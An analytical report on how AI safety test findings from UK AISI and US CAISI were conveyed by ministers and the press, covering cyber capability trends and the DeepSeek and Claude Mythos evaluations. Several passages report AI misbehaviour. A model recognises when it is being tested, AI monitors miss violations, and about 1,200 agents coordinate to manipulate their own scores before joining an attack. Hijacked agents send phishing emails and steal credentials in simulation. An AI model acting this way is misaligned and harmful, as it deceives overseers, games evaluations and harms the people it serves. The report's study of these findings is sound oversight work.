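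On the Monday afternoon Burnham gave evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other select committees. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) came out at 2.58 pm. No 10 published its news release at 3.14 pm and the letter ten minutes later, so reporters in a hurry may well have read the release first. Burnham also wrote a two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), which No 10 published at 7.49 pm.

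It is unclear whether a head of research signed the letter. *Burnham* (Self, 2026), an article for Politics.co.uk, describes Burnikell as AISI's director of research, but UKTN reported in August that he was its chief strategy officer.

### The evidence behind the letter

AISI's own tests supplied only part of the evidence. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, summarises the rest, much of which came from the companies. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directs AI agents that together do nearly six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, gives the same figure and dates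 it to August.

These figures measure how much work the companies hand to AI, which is different from how much faster they make progress. Suppose that AI did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. The speed of research would rise by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

According to ai-monitor, the letter also cites a METR estimate, based on internal data, that models are now improving about twice as fast as before. This estimate and the 26% figure could both be right if AI also speeds up the work that people lead, but the 26% alone would not show that the pace has doubled.

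AISI's tests provide more evidence about control than about speed. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current model, recognised that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. This makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. When Astra had to monitor another model, it missed 19% of the known rule violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. That is a bad sign for companies that use AI to check AI. ai-monitor reports that Anthropic has about 30,000 agents working at once on its internal platform, and that people look at only about 50 of every 100,000 transcripts flagged by an automated system.

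The letter also cited the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated, coordinated over five days to manipulate their own scores, and about 700 of them then joined the attack. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. The incident shows that oversight can fail badly at a leading company, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

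The directors also raised a problem with the timing of government tests. Companies use their most capable models internally for months before government testers see them, according to ai-monitor. A test shortly before release would come too late to catch a risk that arose while the company was using the model to help build its successor.

None of this evidence directly measures whether AI will outpace oversight. The directors had to judge that from company figures, an outside estimate, their own tests and one serious incident, so it was important that they told Burnham how unsure they were.

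### What happened to "highly uncertain"

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" if developments continue on their current course. Burnham read the whole sentence to the committee, including the qualifier, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He added that it was "not all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist.

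No 10 left both the directors' conclusion and the words "highly uncertain" out of its news release. It kept some weaker hedges, such as "could" and "looks like". Headline writers also tended to keep "could", as in Woollacott's (2026) IT Pro article, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

| Version | Wording | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The directors' letter | Capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" | "highly uncertain", "could", and a condition about the current course |
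| Burnham to MPs | The same sentence, read aloud | All of them |
| No 10's paraphrase of Burnham | "it looks like we could be approaching" AI development with little or no human role | "looks like", "could" |
| No 10's quotation from Burnham | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" | None on the tipping point |
| PoliticsHome headline | AI "Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It" | "could" |
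| Woollacott headline | "AI could soon operate without human control" | "could" |
| Self headline | "AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'" | None |

The subject changed as well as the degree of confidence. The directors compared how fast AI's capabilities and people's ability to oversee them are growing. No 10 wrote mainly about AI that builds itself without human direction, known as recursive self-improvement. The two issues are connected, but AI could outpace oversight while people still directed all the research. The word "soon" in the IT Pro headline also suggests a rough timeframe, which is absent from the directors' sentence.

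Lack of space explains some of this. "Could" fits in any headline, but "highly uncertain" needs more words to say who is uncertain and about what. Self and Reuters both quoted the full qualifier further down their articles. No 10 had less excuse, because its release runs to several hundred words, though it published the letter the same afternoon.

Even in the full sentence, "could" is compatible with a chance of 5% or 60%, and "highly uncertain" doesn't narrow it down. Burnham could reasonably set up a committee at either figure, but he would want to know which was closer before asking companies to stop training new models.

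A second statement from the letter changed more when it was reported. The directors wrote that AI able to improve itself with no people involved "has come a lot closer in recent months". AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), which cites Reuters, presented this as a finding that self-improvement "has sped up sharply". A reader of that version would think that AI was already improving itself, and now faster than before. In Denmark, the newspaper Jyllands-Posten published Fischer-Nielsen's *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (2026) under a headline about the letter sending a chill down people's spines.

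Press coverage also made Burnham's statement about the DWP attack sound more certain. According to No 10, he said that investigations were continuing but that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it. Self kept that version near the end of the article, but wrote at the start that Burnham had "confirmed" the use of AI. Woollacott called the incident an "AI-fuelled attack".

### The cyber doubling time

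The directors also cited a measurement of how fast AI is getting better at hacking. Woollacott reported that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then showed even faster improvement.

The eight-month figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI asked experts to estimate how long a person would need for each cyber task, then calculated the task length at which models succeeded half the time. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. The detailed findings give a doubling time of "roughly eight months, as an estimated upper bound". AISI was already losing these caveats in its executive summary, before any minister or journalist became involved.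 The summary gives "roughly eight months" in one place and, in another, states that performance in some areas "is doubling every eight months".

The eight-month doubling time was an upper bound, so the true time could have been shorter. Without the words "upper bound", a minister might have thought AI was progressing more slowly than it was and expected too much time to prepare.

The "under five months" figure comes from AISI's estimate of 4.7 months, which it made internally in February 2026 and published in May. The estimate applies to an 80% success rate and the low cap of 2.5 million tokens. "Under five" is a sensible shortening because it avoids false precision and fits AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months. But AISI calculated that range only by leaving out one model at a time, so it isn't a full margin of error.

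The fall from eight months to under five comes partly from where AISI started counting, so it does not show that progress sped up between November and February, when AISI made the two estimates. The November estimate drew on results going back to early 2023, while the February one covered an overlapping period that began in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. AISI had also begun timing human experts on some tasks by the time it published the second estimate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar pattern in work by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, which tested its tasks with ten security professionals.

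The last column of this table shows how many times as long the tasks would become in a year at each rate, calculated as 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months).

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | From early 2023 | About 8 months at most | At least 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
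| Lyptus Research, cyber | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's data on software tasks, analysed by AISI | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The recent estimates agree fairly well, given that they come from different groups using different tasks. This is good evidence that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to six months.

The pace of progress since February is harder to determine. AISI wrote in May that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the trend, but that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster one. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer measure where it would start to fail. The statement that the newest models are improving "even faster" is probably right, but nobody can tell from those tests how much faster. AISI may have had newer results by November.

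Woollacott's account leaves out the success rate, the token cap and AISI's warning that the trend is "not a future prediction". It is a paraphrase, so the directors may have included them in the letter. The missing limits affect the results in different ways. The token cap makes the models look weaker than they are, while testing only some of the skills that a real attack requires can make them look stronger.

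The directors' trend does not measure how many people are attacking. To describe that, Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Woollacott specifies that these were attacks reported to the NCSC. Some of the rise could come from victims reporting more attacks or investigators getting better at spotting AI, but a jump that large is hard to dismiss.

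### What the government announced

Burnham announced several measures on the day he published the letter, and the evidence most directly supports those on cyber defence. He ordered an investigation into the DWP attack and asked the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant, to commission a rapid review of every department's defences. The government also promised to consider whether its own services should come under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The DWP attack alone would have justified much of this, and the trend AISI reported is a reason to do it quickly.

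Setting up a new AI Cabinet committee, which Burnham will chair, requires much less evidence because it costs little. Even a small chance that the directors are right would justify it. The letter makes setting up the committee reasonable, but it does not show that the committee will help.

Burnham's largest proposal was a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree under Britain's presidency in 2027. It has four parts, and the letter supports them to different degrees:

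- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. This has the most direct support, because the directors relied heavily on what companies chose to disclose. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".
- People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The letter supports the aim but casts doubt on whether anyone can achieve it yet, since the directors found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.
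- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The weaknesses in oversight make this reasonable, though it would also give AISI more work and influence.
- AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The cyber results support the second half, but the letter's evidence has little to do with the first.

None of the evidence known to be in the letter shows that a G20 agreement would change what companies do. The Manchester summit is also not until November 2027. By then, AI could complete cyber tasks about six times as long as today's if the length kept doubling every 4.7 months. The Straits Times reported that Burnham accepted the world couldn't wait until then, and No 10 said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

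Two days after the hearing, Narayan, the AI minister, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). AISI's tests don't show that AI can break into a well-defended bank, but the advice is still defensible as a precaution because a second account usually costs nothing.

### Doubts about the letter

No detailed public rebuttal of the letter appears to have come out in its first few days, nor any reply by AISI to critics. But research from the previous month gives a reason to doubt that AI is close to building itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen it. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement,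 despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

The experiment covered only one technique, and it tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. AI might still speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas. The result is therefore stronger evidence against fully automated research than against the directors' claim that AI is already accelerating development.

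AISI was more open about the possibility of a slowdown in its *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter. The primer explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that there are reasons progress "could slow down as well as speed up". A minister who read only No 10's release would not have learned this.

A sceptic might also object that the directors' warning is hard to disprove. If clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may arrive only once it has begun, a lack of evidence today is compatible with both safety and danger. The directors could fairly answer that this is a reason to start collecting better evidence now, and the primer discusses what governments would need to track. A prime minister could also ask AISI to state in advance which results would make it more or less worried.

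## What ministers said about the DeepSeek and Claude Mythos tests

By the time AISI's directors wrote to Burnham in November 2026, ministers had spoken publicly about two other government tests. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, commented on CAISI's evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In April 2026 two British ministers wrote to businesses about AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Lutnick drew a political conclusion that the tests could not establish. The British ministers left out important limits on AISI's findings, but most of their advice was still sound.

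### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI tested the models after DeepSeek had released them, so this was not a pre-deployment test. The best known, R1, had been available to download since January 2025. CAISI did the work because President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. CAISI's brief also covered security weaknesses and foreign influence in "adversary" AI, so the evaluation had a political purpose from the start.

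CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The main findings in the table come from NIST's news release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber, where the gap was largest, it solved over 20% more tasks. |
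| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. |
| Hijacking | Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions. |
| Jailbreaking | With a common technique for getting past safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%. |
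| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. |

In a hijacking attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. CAISI tests whether the agent then follows those instructions instead of its user's. In the DeepSeek tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulation.

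Some of these figures are hard to interpret without the full report. "12 times more likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a minister might respond differently to each. "Over 20% more tasks" is ambiguous too. If DeepSeek solved 50 tasks in 100, the American model solved more than 60 on one reading and more than 70 on the other.

CAISI described its findings as preliminary and limited to certain subjects, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It also warned about the cost comparison and about differences in how it had set up the models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service. Its security results therefore describe the models and don't show what DeepSeek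 does with customer data.

### What Lutnick and NIST added

In the news release, Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that this weakness "isn't just technical" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

"Dominates" is a strong but defensible word for a lead on almost every benchmark. "Far behind" fits the cyber results better than the general knowledge results. In its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, CAISI showed V3.1 close to the American models on knowledge questions but far behind them on cyber.

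The rest of Lutnick's statement goes beyond the findings that NIST published. CAISI had tested one Chinese company's models, so its results can't support a judgement about all foreign AI, which includes French and Canadian models. The danger of relying on a model also depends on how it is used. A hospital that lets a DeepSeek agent read incoming email has good reason to worry about hijacking, while a historian who uses the same model offline to summarise old newspapers has much less. Somebody has to weigh these risks against the alternatives, because benchmarks don't measure that trade-off.

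NIST was more careful than Lutnick about danger, writing that the shortcomings "may pose" risks. It was less careful about cost, using the heading "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" for a comparison that involved only one American model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5-mini.

NIST printed Lutnick's statement above the findings, and some readers did not separate the two. The trade publication MeriTalk gave its article the headline *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, which credits the testers with the politician's phrase. It also got the cost figure wrong, writing that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. If the American model costs 35% less, then DeepSeek's relative cost is:

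1 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.54

DeepSeek was therefore about 54% more expensive, so in this case the retelling made the Chinese model look better than it was.

US Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking results give that proposal some support, since officials' devices hold passwords and confidential email, but much less support to a general rule against foreign AI.

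### Was the evaluation political?

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford has a stake in the argument because he makes AI models with their restrictions removed, but some of the criticisms are fair. DeepSeek's own app sends the user's prompts to servers in China, while running the downloaded weights sends nothing to DeepSeek. NIST's release cited downloads as a sign of the models' spread and warned of national security risks without explaining this distinction. Hartford also objected that CAISI had looked for Chinese political bias but not for American bias.

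However, running a model locally doesn't prevent hijacking. An agent on a company's own computer can still follow instructions in a malicious email and send its passwords to an attacker. Hartford also stressed that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware in the weights, but NIST's published findings did not allege any.

Hartford also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. That is wrong, because the comparison included gpt-oss, which has downloadable weights. But one such model is too few to show whether poor security is peculiar to DeepSeek or common among open models. The private benchmarks are harder to judge, because outsiders can't reproduce the results but developers also can't train their models on the questions.

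The strongest argument for the measurements is the size of the security gaps. Even if CAISI had tried only 50 malicious requests on each side, the margin of error on the difference between 94% and 8% would be about 10 percentage points, far too small to explain a gap of 86 points. CAISI's reasons for choosing DeepSeek don't affect that calculation, though they could have affected which tests it ran.

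The jailbreaking result matters especially to businesses that put the model in a product and expect it to refuse harmful requests. Weak safeguards save a determined criminal only some effort, because anyone with the skill can retrain an open model to remove them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* used CAISI's safeguard results to argue for restrictions, noting that one DeepSeek model had complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. It also accepted that users can inspect open models and run them on American hardware, which removes some of the risk.

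### Later evidence on DeepSeek

CAISI later found a flaw in some American results. On Cybench's 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 had found answers on the internet in three of its attempts, while DeepSeek's two R1 models had never done so. If GPT-5 tried each puzzle once and all three attempts counted as correct, its score would have been 7.5 percentage points too high. CAISI did not show whether this affected the 2025 comparison.

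The cost finding did not hold for DeepSeek's next major model. In May 2026 CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in its comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An official still relying on the 2025 headline would have given a minister outdated advice about cost.

CAISI still found a performance gap but now expressed it as time, putting V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched models released only two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which partly answers the suspicion that it picks tests to suit a political conclusion.

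CAISI also combined the results into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the difference in odds is:

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5 times

On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. This comparison relies on a single score, and so on the assumption that one general ability explains all the results, but the gap varied a great deal by subject. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on one set of hacking puzzles and V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, while on one mathematics test they scored 100% and 97%.

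British tests suggest a similar delay in cyber capabilities. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quoted AISI's finding that V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier, on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. Other Chinese models may not share DeepSeek's security problems, though. In July 2026, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted publicly known hijacking attacks, which is further evidence against treating all foreign AI alike.

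### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected companies and organisations, including AISI. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. In AISI's runs of The Last Ones, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit.

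AISI had directed the model to attack and given it access to the network, so the attempts did not show whether it could break in from outside or would attack anyone unprompted. The network also had no active defenders, and AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs.

Journalists prominently reported the main limit of the Claude Mythos test, which was that the target systems were weakly defended. The Decoder headlined its article *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* and listed the absence of defenders among its key points. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, opened by reporting that AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

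### What officials told businesses

On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, then technology secretary and security minister, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They did not mention that the test network was undefended or that Anthropic was restricting access to the model.

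The ministers also wrote that AISI assessed "frontier model capabilities" to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview contains no such figure. AISI did not publish its 4.7-month estimate until May, so businesses could not check in April what the ministers meant.

Four months may be a rounded version of 4.7, or AISI may have given ministers a newer estimate. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with 5.9-fold at 4.7 months. The letter also changed what was doubling, which is a clearer mistake. AISI had estimated the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete, but a reader of the letter could easily think that AI was becoming twice as good at everything every four months. The trade body techUK passed the figure on to its members the next day in *Government issues open letter to business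 leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The government's update log for the Kendall and Jarvis letter records only one change, the addition of guidance to the cover page on 22 April.

Natalie Black, a director at the communications regulator Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services on 21 April that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). A company that received both letters would have read that the same tests showed both a substantial and an incremental improvement. Each description fits part of the evidence, since AISI had reported "continued improvement" on separate puzzles and "significant improvement" on long attacks. Black linked to AISI's evaluation, so a careful reader could have resolved the conflict.

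The next day, in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) told the government's annual cyber security conference that "in testing" Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about. That claim came from Anthropic, as the law firm CMS made clear in *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). Jarvis soon added that AISI had tested the model, so listeners might have assumed that a government institute had counted the flaws. AISI's published tests used simulated systems, and it described tracking AI's performance on real ones as future work.

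*UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, a Sky News report (Manthorpe, 2026), quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that new models were "not finding new attacks" but exposing more weaknesses. He said the organisations most exposed would be those with unpatched, badly written or obsolete software. Horne called the models "warning shots" but did not consider AI a national security threat at that point. He also thought that finding flaws with AI could help defenders in the long run, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

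In May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement to those firms. They wrote, without citing a test, that current models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at lower cost. AISI's results support this for some isolated tasks, but AISI had also warned that AI struggles with certain tasks that people do quickly.

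The table shows which limits reached businesses in these five statements. Horne's column covers only what Sky published.

| Limit | Ministers' letter | Ofcom's letter | Jarvis's speech | Horne's interview | Financial authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test network had no active defenders | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The model already had access to the network | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
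| Few people could use Mythos Preview | Absent | Absent | Absent | In Sky's text, not Horne's words | Mythos not named |
| Poorly defended organisations are most exposed | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |

### Did the advice need the caveats?

Most of the advice did not depend on the missing caveats. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber security at board level, get a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and sign up for NCSC warnings. They said these were the same steps companies should take against ordinary attacks. A company with weak defences should take them whether or not an AI can defeat strong defences, and AISI had given similar advice.

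The missing caveats matter more for expensive measures. In the same speech, Jarvis promised to build AI-powered defences "at national scale" for the country's most critical networks. If those networks are already well defended, AISI's tests are weak evidence of how much danger Mythos poses to them. The AISI result added less to the case for acting than its place in the speech suggested, though Jarvis had other reasons, including a doubling in nationally significant cyber incidents in a year.

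Banks are in a similar position, since many have strong defences. In their statement, the financial authorities suggested that firms consider automated, AI-enabled protection, which could cost far more than routine updates. But they also said that firms which had neglected the basics would become more exposed, and that the statement introduced no new expectations. A well-run bank could therefore read it as a reason to check its existing plans.

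In April, access to Mythos was limited and an ordinary criminal could not sign up to use it, which affected how soon companies needed to act. Kendall and Jarvis expected similar models to follow, and they did within months. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a Chinese model whose developer planned to release the weights by the end of that month. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, though it averaged only 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The two institutes again limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems.

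The estimate of Mythos Preview's ability also rose. By May a later version had completed both of AISI's simulated networks, which makes "substantially" look like a better word than "incrementally". AISI still had no results from defended networks, so the later tests did not justify leaving out that caveat.

### How the two cases differ

The British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, had more reason to hurry than Lutnick. Their letter was about a new capability that might soon spread, and they published it eight days after the capability became public. Lutnick was commenting on models that people could already download, and nothing in the findings required a statement that day. Haste might explain why Kendall and Jarvis didn't mention that the test network was undefended, though adding "in tests on undefended networks" would have taken little time.

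The two governments also published the political statements differently. NIST, an agency in Lutnick's department, included his statement in the same release as the testers' findings. Kendall and Jarvis signed a separate letter, and AISI published its evaluation on its website in its own words. Officials probably drafted much of both statements, but the drafts are not public, so it is unclear whether any tester objected to the wording.

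The main fault in Lutnick's statement was its conclusion about foreign AI, which adding CAISI's caveats would not have corrected. The British letter left out a caveat and changed the subject from the length of cyber tasks to AI's capabilities in general. In his speech, Jarvis repeated a company's claim without attributing it to the company.

Lutnick was more restrained about Kimi K3 in July 2026. He said it remained behind America's leading models, as the two institutes had found.

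## How test findings reach other agencies

AISI and CAISI also send findings to agencies whose staff know far more about the subject than a minister. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its analysts already understand simulated attacks and can ask for transcripts when a summary is unclear. Staff with security clearance can also discuss real attackers' methods, which a public report has to leave out. Caveats should therefore be easier to keep than in a submission to a minister.

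An agency often adds its own judgement to a test finding before passing it on. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC describes its formal assessments as combining classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources into "independent key judgments". A test score is one of several inputs, so a hospital that reads the final advice may not be able to tell which parts came from a test, which from intelligence, and which are the agency's opinion.

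### Agency experts in the American tests

Experts who help run a test can learn its limits directly. When US AISI tested o1 in late 2024, it had help with the cyber tests from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. Experts from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to US AISI and UK AISI. The institutes did not publish what these experts did, but any who followed the work closely would have known about o1's trouble with software tools before anyone drafted a summary.

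In November 2024, a month before the o1 report, the Commerce Department announced a standing group for such work, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. US AISI chaired it, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the NIH. All four bodies that helped with o1 had a place on the taskforce, so it may have arranged their help, though the institutes didn't mention this. TRAINS outlasted the Biden administration, and CAISI still convenes it. Its members can comment on how CAISI tests models, so a biologist or a codebreaker can object to a misleading claim before it reaches senior officials. Its discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell how often members raise such objections.

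In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden also told US AISI to report to the president within 270 days and at least once a year after that. Each report had to summarise the test findings, explain whether any of the risks needed action, and assess whether the tests' scientific methods were adequate. The requirement to assess methods was unusual because it would have shown the president the tests' weaknesses along with their results.

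The first report would have been due in July 2025, but no such report appears to be public. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and ordered a review of the policies that followed from it. It is unclear whether the reporting duty survived.

### The 2026 arrangements

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave the NSA a much larger role and told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and others. The commerce secretary takes part through NIST's director, so CAISI's testers may still contribute evidence.

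The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it significant that an intelligence agency was chosen to lead the evaluation of commercial AI. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies can decline to share a model early but can't opt out of the NSA's oversight.

"Covered" is a yes-or-no label, and it can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the NSA set the threshold at cyber tasks that take a human expert ten hours. AISI's summer 2026 estimates for the most capable models were about 2 hours with a small token budget and about 14 hours with a large one, so whether those models were covered would depend on the token budget. An official who saw only the label would not know that.

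According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, the order also provides for developers to give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to confidentiality terms. The White House finished the detailed framework at the start of August. An official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) but would not describe the contents. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also withheld the testing metrics and the start date.

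CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to release it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favoured large companies, which had seen the rules, over open-source developers, who mostly had not.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews, cited two people who said officials were choosing which companies got early access to new models. The White House replied that it does not approve private companies' releases. That month it also launched a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share information about software flaws.

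| American arrangement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| TRAINS Taskforce, from November 2024 | Still running under CAISI |
| Reports to the president on findings and methods, from October 2024 | Unclear, and no report appears to be public |
| Voluntary agreements between CAISI and developers | In place, with three new ones in May 2026 |
| The NSA's classified benchmarking, from June 2026 | Ordered by the president, with no public results |
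| Framework for early access, from August 2026 | Finished, but still unpublished on 10 September |

### What the NCSC added to the Zero Energy result

In Britain, AISI and the NCSC sometimes write advice together. They co-wrote the blog post behind AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which explains how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, detect attacks and respond to them. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by DSIT and the NCSC, cites AISI's evaluations as evidence of rapid progress but warns that testing in artificial environments gives only a limited understanding of the real world.

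On 1 December 2026, two days after AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, the NCSC published advice based on a new AISI test called Zero Energy. The test simulates the network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with the NCSC and included many recommended defences. AISI explained that in earlier simulations, experts had arranged vulnerabilities into a chain for the model to follow. They planted no such path in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own route to succeed.

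KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a trade website article, reports that AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, but an infrastructure problem ended the twelfth run early. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the network, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

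Chance is a small part of the uncertainty here. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were p, the probability of 12 successes in a row would be p¹². That probability falls below 5% when p is less than:

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

The model can probably complete this attack at least three times in four. But all 12 runs were on one network, and more runs on that network would not show how the model would perform on a different one.

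The table sets AISI's results and limits beside the judgements that the NCSC added, as KBY Technologies reported them.

| Subject | AISI | NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Two models completed the attack in every finished run | "a significant step up in cyber capability" |
| Defenders | Nobody was watching the network, so the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection | Such attacks would probably be detectable |
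| Realism | The network is smaller than most companies' networks and has no cloud systems or real users | The results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation |
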